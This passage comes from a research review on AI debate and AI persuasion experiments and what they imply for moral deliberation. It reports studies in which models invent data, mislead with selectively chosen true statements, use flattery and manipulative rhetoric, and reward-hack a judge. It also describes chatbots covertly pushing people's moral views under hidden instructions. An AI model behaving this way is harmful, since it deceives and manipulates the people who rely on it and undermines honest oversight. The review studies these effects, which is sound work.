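|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of copies, the truth was at a disadvantage, possibly because the false views were more persuasive. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models may instead have held more firmly to the false views because of how they responded to their instructions.

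Discussion made varied panels more accurate, but the gain was statistically significant only with seven judges, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. We can't tell whether the gain came from using different models or from giving them different backgrounds. By contrast, forcing panels of copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of that loss came from panels in which the majority had started with the true view.

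### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether presentation can sway people even when an opponent can reply. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. For each story, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had thought him guilty. Both models could interpret the story's facts but not invent new ones. The judges had not read the stories.

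The experimenters then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

- Anchoring changed where earlier information appeared in the argument, to exploit people's tendency to rely on what they hear first.
- The fallacy version used faulty reasoning, such as misrepresenting the opponent or pretending that there were only two possibilities.
- The jargon version used technical or legal-sounding language that added nothing.
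- The verbose version was longer and included an additional supporting reason. (An extra reason might legitimately persuade someone, so this version did not test length alone.)

Each of 369 participants judged one of 68 debates. On average, the manipulations raised the share of participants who chose the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four manipulations ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the experiment doesn't establish which of them worked.

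Liu and colleagues also tested the manipulated debates on six language models before showing them to people. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise they rewrote it. The 8.6 points therefore come from tricks that had already worked on at least one model, and a typical trick may do less. Tricks selected this way may still be the relevant case for AI debate, since training a debater to win would also tend to remove tricks that fail.

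The manipulations helped whichever side used them. This shows that an argument's appeal can affect a verdict independently of its quality, as in the selection model, even when the debater has an opponent. It doesn't show that falsehood beats truth, because the side accusing the real culprit used the manipulations as often as the other side did.

Only 30% of judges (88 people) correctly identified the manipulated side. They were less likely to choose it, doing so 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Perhaps attention to physical evidence made them more accurate, or perhaps more careful people tend to write about it.

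Speaking order seemed to matter even more than the manipulations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference might come from the stories themselves. The two figures average about 52%, so the correct side had hardly any advantage in these debates.

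### Critics who know more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked whether a critic could help a weaker model decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward in training. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it, and the critic then agreed or disagreed. The weaker model, acting as judge, had full access to the problem, the solution and the arguments.

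Nobody had to defend an assigned position, which makes the comparison with consultancy fairer than in most earlier experiments, where the adviser had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Here the adviser defended only its own solution, and the question was whether adding a critic helped.

The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested. In those pairs, the judge's score for identifying both right and wrong solutions rose by 7 to 16 points. The main benefit was that judges accepted wrong solutions less often. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

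In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. One such judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of testing it. Because the unsuccessful pairs lacked both a better critic and a judge that kept checking, the experiment can't show how much each factor matters.

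Exchanges after the opening statements made little difference. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. Later exchanges may matter more when debaters learn from the results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train models and found that an extra rebuttal helped more when the judge was weak. Without an opponent, the trained model learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task well. For example, it wrote "The judge is convinced" in its own argument.

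### Selecting strategies that win

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, studied what happens when people select debate strategies for persuasiveness over many rounds. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Models followed these instructions in debates about hidden texts. After each tournament, the experimenters discarded the worst half of the instructions in each family and had a model write variations on the rest, for 20 generations. (One family, of deliberately bad strategies, lost its best members instead.)

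In one version, an instruction scored well if debaters using it won. In the other, a pair of instructions scored well if the debaters using them led the judge to the right answer. Reedi and colleagues then compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used for selection with its accuracy on new ones. Much lower accuracy on the new questions would mean that the strategies had adapted to the questions used for selection.

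Accuracy dropped less for strategies selected for persuasion than for those selected for truth in 10 of 12 comparisons. The difference was largest for the smallest model with only three questions, where accuracy fell by 11.7 points after selection for truth and rose by 2.3 after selection for persuasion. With 100 questions, the difference was at most about three points, and in one case it favoured selection for truth.

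One likely explanation is that a pair of strategies can easily do well on three questions by luck. In the persuasion tournament, each strategy argued for both the right and the wrong answer, so suiting the right answers to those questions was not enough to score well. A small drop also doesn't imply high accuracy, since a strategy that always left the judge guessing would have no drop. But Reedi and colleagues found that the strategies selected for persuasion often did at least as well on new questions as those selected for truth.

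In one set of results, strategies that won more debates also led to much more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.89. The comparison included every family of strategies, so the deliberately bad ones probably made the correlation stronger. The experimenters measured accuracy with both debaters using the same strategy. When two debaters lie equally well, the one with the right answer may still have the better case, but the results are little evidence of what happens when a liar faces an honest opponent.

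In the tournament example that Reedi and colleagues describe, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The deceptive strategies began with instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data", and later versions told the debater to claim unmatched expertise and an overwhelming consensus. Reedi and colleagues conclude that nobody should select for persuasion alone, because doing so can encourage deception.

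### Arguing against one's own beliefs

The experiments above were not about morality. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used subjective questions with no answer key, most of them moral dilemmas. The researchers first asked four language models for their views several times in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same across wordings, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another, sometimes for their own view and sometimes against it, with a fifth model as judge.

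All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared single arguments without being told who wrote them, it rated those that went against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues (2025) suggest that arguing for something one doesn't believe may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

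They take the first result to support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. I think another explanation is at least as likely. The judge may have shared many of the debaters' beliefs, since language models learn from similar material. A model arguing for its own view would then often be telling the judge something the judge already believed. The judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, so its own view probably mattered a great deal.

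Even if believing a position makes a debater more persuasive, that helps people reach the truth only when the belief is true. A slaveholder who sincerely believes in slavery might argue for it better than an abolitionist paid to defend it.

The models also often chose to argue against their own view when the experimenters described a judge who held the opposite one.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Ground truth | Evidence available to the judge | Judge | Effect |
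|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Answers about a text | The debate, but not the text | People and models | Accuracy rose from 60% to 88% for people and from 48% to 76% for models |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Statements about science and technology | The debate and the judge's own knowledge | People and models | Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% for people; mixed for models |
| Liu and colleagues | Known culprits | The debaters' account of the story | People | Manipulation shifted choices by 8.6 points |
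| Elasky and colleagues | Correct code and puzzle solutions | The whole problem and the proposed solution | Weaker models | Better verdicts in three of five pairs |
| Reedi and colleagues | Answers about a text | The debate, but not the text | Models | Selecting for persuasion carried over to new questions better in 10 of 12 comparisons |
| Carro and colleagues (2025) | None | The question and the arguments | A model | Debaters won more often when arguing for their own beliefs |

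Debate seems to help most when it gives the judge information she lacks and can use. The judges in the hidden-text experiments lacked nearly all the relevant information, and in the coding experiments a good critic could point to a case in which a program failed. Debate could help less with questions about supersonic aircraft when the models already had the facts.

Debate doesn't always help judges who lack information. The judges in the detective story debates hadn't read the stories either, and they did little better than chance. Both sides could cite true facts, and many readers had found the wrong suspect convincing. So for debate to help, the evidence must also favour one answer clearly enough for the judge to notice.

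Opposition may also work partly by making judges harder to persuade, which protects those who start out right but makes mistaken ones harder to correct. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), model judges assessed claims about Covid and climate change. A single adviser improved their accuracy more than debate did when the adviser was right, and reduced it more when the adviser was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar contrast when instructed to hold a view. So did the judge of the moral dilemmas, which stuck to one side 78% of the time with a single adviser and more often in a debate.

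The results on speaking order also conflict. People judging the detective stories favoured whoever spoke first, but the model judging moral dilemmas favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns. Having the last word can't fully explain this difference, because the second speaker has it in both formats. The judges were also different, and four stories are too few to resolve the conflict.

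### What transfers to moral questions

Some of debate's benefit should carry over to the factual parts of a moral dispute, where a debater can quote a survey or point out its flaws. But debaters have no text to quote or program to run when they disagree about a basic premise, such as whether a hen's pain matters as much as a person's. The debater arguing for the truth might still have a small advantage there, but none of these experiments measures it.

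Influences unrelated to truth, such as jargon, length and speaking order, can also affect verdicts on questions that have no answer key. They can affect a verdict about hens as easily as one about a burglary, and perhaps more easily, because the judge of a moral question has no physical evidence to fall back on. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that the format of a debate influenced the moral judgments of models debating 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. As a rough comparison, people in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues scored about eight points above chance, and the manipulations in the detective stories had an effect of about nine points. If both figures applied to the same debate, the false side could cancel the truth's advantage by using such manipulations against an opponent who didn't.

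Whether voting helps depends on how accurate the judges are. If three judges are each right 58% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 62% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 35% of the time. Carro and colleagues (2026) arranged for half of their judges to start with the right general view, but nothing guarantees that balance in a society with a moral prejudice. Weighting votes by confidence has the same weakness. It worked for facts about technology because confident people were more often right, but slaveholders were presumably quite confident too, and nobody can check whether confident people are more often right about basic moral premises.

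A varied panel of judges gives some protection because its members are less likely to share a prejudice, but it can't help if none of them holds the right view. A panel of twelve copies of one model offers little more protection than a single judge, because the copies are likely to share the same prejudices.

An ethics committee could take some precautions without knowing the right answer. It could hear the same debate in both orders, give each side equal space, have someone rewrite both cases in plain language, and collect its members' verdicts before they talk. If the verdict changes when the speakers swap places or the jargon is removed, something other than the merits of the arguments was influencing it. A verdict that stays the same may still be wrong, because these tests wouldn't detect a prejudice that every member shares.

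## Experiments with a single AI persuader

In a debate, an opponent can point out invented facts, but people who ask a chatbot a question usually hear from nobody else and have to catch any mistakes themselves. Researchers have measured how much such conversations change people's views on political issues, reasoning problems and conspiracy theories. The largest study is about politics, where questions seldom have an established correct answer, so it can show how accurate the AI's claims were but not whether people ended up closer to the truth.

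### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100. Most then had a text conversation, lasting nine minutes on average, with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of one of 707 stances. Afterwards they rated the statements again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that people who talked to the model ended up, on average, 10 points closer to its stance than the control group.

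To measure accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of messages, these scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, which is good enough for comparing groups of conversations but not for settling whether any one claim is true. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

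Tailoring the conversation to the participant's views and background, a method of persuasion that people worry about, added only about 0.4 points. The instructions given to the model mattered more. When the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved people by 8.3 points on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, a gain of 27%. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing, worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive.

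The researchers also tried post-training, which is further training after a model's initial training. In one method, a reward model predicted how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score, so it selected for persuasiveness, as in the model discussed earlier. This method added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-source models achieved without it. Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model.

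Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) suggest that these models' replies may have been more alike, giving the reward model less to choose between.

The changes that made models more persuasive mostly made their claims less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
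| Reward model chooses each reply (open-source models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open-source models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 (all models) | −10 to −16 (the two most persuasive models) |

Surprisingly, the instruction to use facts lowered the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In one of the experiments, it also lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56%.

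### Whether the inaccurate claims did the persuading

These figures don't show that lies persuade better than facts. The accuracy of an argument's claims also doesn't settle whether its conclusion is right, since someone can support a good housing policy with an invented statistic or a bad one with real statistics. The researchers chose a politically balanced set of stances and did not try to say which were right, so the study doesn't measure whether right stances are more or less persuasive than wrong ones.

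The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was how many checkable claims it made, which the researchers call information density. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between the conditions they tested.

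Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that inaccurate claims are a by-product of making many claims rather than part of what persuades people. In one test, they told a large model to make up information. Its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. This test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also compared all their conditions and found no sign that those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims.

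One plausible explanation is that a model asked for 25 facts runs out of well-supported ones and fills the rest of the conversation with doubtful ones. If listeners can't tell the difference, the doubtful claims persuade as well as the well-supported ones, but no better.

The researchers also looked at the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, instructions and training. In these, the AI moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. It made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%. Participants therefore heard roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 in a typical conversation, which makes it hard to say whether they were better informed.

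This is some evidence that more persuasive arguments tend to be worse, which would make selecting the most persuasive one harmful. But accurate claims are only one part of a good argument, and the study doesn't show whether more persuasive arguments are worse overall.

### AI against expert humans

If AI persuades by supplying large amounts of information, it should be more persuasive than people who write more slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants discussed one of ten British policies by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The researchers compared these participants' final opinions with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

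The AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and the best performers from a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people by 5.6 points. It also faced 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

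For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, an increase that could be due to chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

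The researchers then made the AI's replies shorter and slower. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, whereas the debaters had written about 54 words in 95 seconds. When the AI had to write about 55 words per reply and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

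Slowing the AI also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants said they learned less from it and found its arguments weaker. Their sense that it understood them also fell, but only about half as much. Because speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation, because the slowed AI made more than twice as many as the debaters did after coaching and did no better. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five.

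Even so, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across the 13 groups of conversations, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of 0.05 with participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up.

The number of claims can be a legitimate reason to change one's mind, since the side with better evidence often has more of it to cite. But a language model can find many facts to support almost any policy. Someone given 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation has about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read and reply, so hardly anyone could check them. A fast persuader therefore has an advantage that doesn't depend on being right. If one member of an ethics committee reads out a model's case and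 a colleague answers from memory, the model's side has this advantage whichever conclusion it supports. The committee could reduce it by limiting both sides to the same small number of claims and taking the time to check them.

The AI's advantage extended to behaviour. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, they gave 14.7 pence more on average after talking to an AI than after talking to professional canvassers.

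Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In the earlier political study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. People who are misled may therefore drift back toward their old view, but a committee that votes the same afternoon will decide before that happens.

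### Trust with and without feedback

Testing whether people resist an adviser who is wrong requires questions with known answers rather than questions about political opinions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 such questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants chose between two answers to each question and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, and answered those questions again.

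The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, then always disagreed with the participant in the fifth. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, an AI adviser that had been right every time persuaded 95% of them, and one that had been wrong every time still persuaded 61%.

The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody told them the right answers. Without this feedback, the students didn't learn whom to trust. The adviser that had always been right persuaded 90%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%.

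These students had discussed questions they were unsure about in the fifth conversation. The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation, while others just saw a message saying which answer was correct. Among those who had conversations, the results were:

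| | Adviser right on the first four questions | Adviser wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Without feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

The 38% and 48% are both shares of students who gave up a correct answer for a false one, so the 38% does not mean that people rejected good advice. The difference could easily be due to chance, as the two groups had only 97 students in total. But strikingly, almost half the students in one group abandoned an answer they had been nearly certain of, on the word of an adviser that had never been right.

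Students who received feedback mostly began by trusting the AI and lost trust when it turned out to be wrong. This is worrying for moral questions, where nobody can supply the right answer after each conversation. A person could take bad moral advice from the same model for years without seeing anything that would lower her trust in it.

The fourth experiment had a final sample of 386 people recruited online, some of whom played the adviser. Participants received feedback, and their adviser was either GPT-5 or another person. Across all the conversations, participants ended on the adviser's side 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with human advisers.

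### When true answers had an advantage

To look for a truth advantage, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from the four experiments. In each conversation, an AI disagreed with the participant, and its track record did not indicate whether it was right. The AI succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 71% when arguing for the false one.

This advantage grew with participants' confidence in their first answer. It was an estimated 1 percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%. Over that range, the AI's estimated chance of persuading people who had been right to accept the false answer fell from 82% to 60%, while its chance of correcting people who had been wrong fell only from 83% to 77%.

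Part of the overall advantage may come from the AI abandoning its assigned answer. Models did so in 8% of the conversations in which the answer was false, but in only one of 1,467 in which it was true. Without those conversations, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence remained.

The AI's explanations also seem to matter. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, among students who received no feedback, the AI succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. When it just stated an answer, it succeeded 25% of the time with true answers and 32% with false ones. So the AI could give better explanations for the true answers, though these probably weren't more plausible at first sight. It used mathematics and general principles more often when arguing for the truth.

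This agrees with the finding that one correct member can convince a group when she can demonstrate the answer. Confident people who were wrong about a physics problem were still fairly easy to correct, presumably because someone could show them why they were wrong. A confident slaveholder would probably have been harder to correct. If confidence in a moral view makes people equally hard to move whether the view is true or false, it gives true views no advantage.

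Flattery, as well as good explanation, was associated with success. The odds of persuading someone who disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the AI's first message contained flattery, even after the researchers controlled for how the person had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

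Conspiracy theories allow a more direct comparison between arguing for truth and arguing for falsehood. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so arguing against one usually meant arguing for the truth.

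Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table gives the average changes and, for conversations in which the AI argued for the theory, the share of its claims that the fact-check rated clearly false.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
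| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

In the first two experiments, with 1,092 and 814 participants, GPT-4o was about equally good at raising and lowering belief. Participants who heard it argue for the theory also rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than those who heard it argue against the theory did. The results for the newer models were mixed, and none suggests a large, consistent truth advantage. They also don't suggest that a model is more persuasive when it lies more, since Claude told fewer lies than Gemini and Grok but raised belief by at least as much. This comparison is rough because the models differ in many other ways.

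Arguments for the true view were more effective by two other measures. In the first experiment, belief fell by at least 40 points for 16% of the people who heard arguments against the theory, but rose by that much for only 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants were asked to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that proportion by at most about 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. A moral deliberator might benefit from the same caution if she had to defend her conclusion in front of others.

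Corrections also worked. After GPT-4o had argued for a theory in the first experiment, another copy rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the experimenters knew which claims were false and told participants about the deception immediately, whereas someone misled by a chatbot at home may never hear a correction.

### Requiring accurate claims

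In the third experiment, with 818 participants, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This made its arguments for conspiracy theories roughly two-thirds less persuasive, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. With the instruction, GPT-4o was therefore more persuasive against conspiracy theories than for them, which was not the case without it.

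Part of the change came from GPT-4o not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was meant to support the theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its earlier effect.

GPT-5.2 did something similar without being told to. When researchers allowed it to invent evidence for the theories, it argued against the theories in 62.5% of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. Belief fell by an average of 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Claude, Gemini and Grok nearly always complied, so this behaviour depends on how developers build a model.

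GPT-4o could still raise belief in false theories while making mostly accurate claims. It could pick out suspicious facts, leave out context, or place true statements side by side to suggest a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points.

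A chatbot could also mislead people in a moral dispute with true statements, as the tobacco advertisement did by leaving out lung cancer, and a fact-checker would find no errors.

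## What changes people's and models' moral judgments

In the experiments on conspiracy theories, researchers could count most losses of belief as improvements because a fact-check had rated most of the theories false. Nobody can score a change of moral view that way, but researchers can still measure what changes people's moral judgments, how long the changes last and whether people act differently afterwards.

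### A contest for the most effective moral argument

In 2019 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000 for a philosophical argument that would lead people to give more to charity. Schwitzgebel had already tried and failed to write one with the philosophers Chris McVey and Joshua May. A true story about a child whom donations had rescued from poverty did raise the average gift, by about $1. Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran the contest to find out whether an argument could succeed without a story.

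The rules in *Philosophy Contest* (Schwitzgebel, 2019) limited entries to 500 words of text. Entrants could use statistics and address the reader as "you", but could not mention individual people, even imaginary ones, or describe suffering vividly. The argument had to be broadly plausible and could not mislead the reader.

Schwitzgebel (2024) reports 90 entries, mostly from professional philosophers, psychologists and behavioural economists. The organisers chose 20 that seemed promising and different from one another. They planned to have 2,500 online workers each read one of the 20, then recruit another 350 readers for each of the five arguments with the highest average donations. A control group of 475 would read a textbook passage about energy. Everyone would have a 10% chance of a $10 bonus and could pledge any part of it to one of six charities. The control group would also read that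 some philosophers think giving is good or a duty, so that hearing this could not by itself explain a difference between the groups.

The winning argument, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, emphasised that a $25 donation can save a child from going blind. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports a test with 2,161 participants. Those who read one of the five finalist arguments gave about $1 more than the control group and expressed more positive attitudes toward donating. The arguments had about the same effect as the story of the rescued child did in the earlier research.

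This is a small, real case of selecting arguments for persuasiveness, and it allows a rough estimate of how much luck contributed. The organisers expected donations to have a standard deviation of about $3 and each argument to get about 100 usable responses in the first round. If all 20 arguments had been equally effective, the luckiest would still have scored about 56 cents too high. The organisers planned to combine these results with those of the second round, in which each finalist would have three times as many new readers, shrinking the error to about 14 cents. Luck therefore can't explain most of the $1, but it could easily have decided which finalist won. In the organisers' simulations, the winner had only about an 85% chance of being one of the two best arguments.

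The contest rewarded anything in 500 words that made online workers give up part of a possible bonus moments later. Schwitzgebel said beforehand that a winning argument might work through something as simple as social authority or a vivid example. The rules excluded deception and the most obvious emotional appeals, but soundness played no part in the selection.

Every entry also argued for giving. If the organisers had asked for arguments for keeping the money, some of those might have lowered donations, and the same test would have identified the most effective one. The contest can therefore show that Lindauer and Singer made a case that was effective at raising donations. I think people ought to give, but the size of the donations is no evidence that they should.

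### Moral judgments of philosophers and students

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether training in moral argument protects people from influences that have nothing to do with merit. They gave professional philosophers and other people moral cases in different orders.

Two well-known moral dilemmas involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In Switch, you can pull a lever that sends it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a large person off a footbridge to his death. Most people say that pulling the lever is permissible and pushing the person is wrong. But people who have just judged Push to be wrong are more likely to say that pulling the lever is wrong too. These order effects were about as large among philosophers as among other participants. In a later experiment, philosophers' choices in a case about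 an epidemic also depended on whether the options mentioned lives saved or lives lost.

In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May argue that the effect of order is probably not irrational. They think people are trying to treat like cases alike. If it is wrong to sacrifice one person for five in Push, it seems wrong in Switch as well.

People may well be doing that, but the effect of order is still a problem. Two philosophers could know the same cases and reason equally carefully, yet reach different verdicts on Switch because one of them read Push first, even though the order isn't evidence about whether pulling the lever is wrong. Rawls allowed that the course of a person's reflection might affect where it ends, and here a difference as small as the order of two cases is enough to change the verdict.

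Arguments can also change moral judgments in ways that look more like learning. Kumar and May describe an experiment in which most participants strongly agreed that, in matters of life and death, people should always do whatever saves the most lives. Their confidence in this principle fell after they read about a surgeon who kills one person and uses his organs to save five patients. In another experiment, people became more accepting of consensual sex between adult siblings after reading that evolution might have given us an automatic aversion to all incest, including harmless cases.

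Arguments that change people's moral judgments may not change their conduct. Kumar and May review studies in which professional ethicists were no more likely than other academics or the general public to vote, return library books, answer students' emails or give to charity. The main exception was eating meat.

A controlled study by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) suggests that an argument can change what people choose to eat. They randomly assigned students in ethics classes to study an argument for either vegetarianism or charitable giving. The argument for vegetarianism was that people should not eat meat from factory farms because it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. The researchers then checked records of what the students bought on campus instead of asking them what they had eaten. In the following weeks, the students who had studied the argument for vegetarianism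 bought slightly more meatless meals than the others did. Kumar and May report that the researchers later replicated the result.

The students were randomly assigned an argument to study, so something about the teaching probably caused the difference. The study is also stronger evidence about conduct than the contest, since the students were buying their own lunches days or weeks later. But it can't show whether they changed their diets because the argument was good. An equally skilful lesson defending meat-eating might also have had an effect, and the study didn't include one.

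### Chatbots with assigned moral aims

Two experiments from 2026 assigned chatbots a direction in which to push people's moral views, and in both the direction did not depend on which view was better.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight actions from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One action was a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance. After rating each action, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the action again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the action, and in the other four a different chatbot discussed a neutral subject such as cats and dogs.

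The moral chatbot was instructed to make the person more lenient if their first rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. Its instructions described it as neutral and forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing.

| Intended change | People in the analysis | Rating before | Rating just after | Rating two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
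| Stricter | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Average ratings in the neutral rounds hardly changed. The ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation, so the experiment gives little reason to think the effects grew. Teng and colleagues, however, conclude that the effects lasted and even grew.

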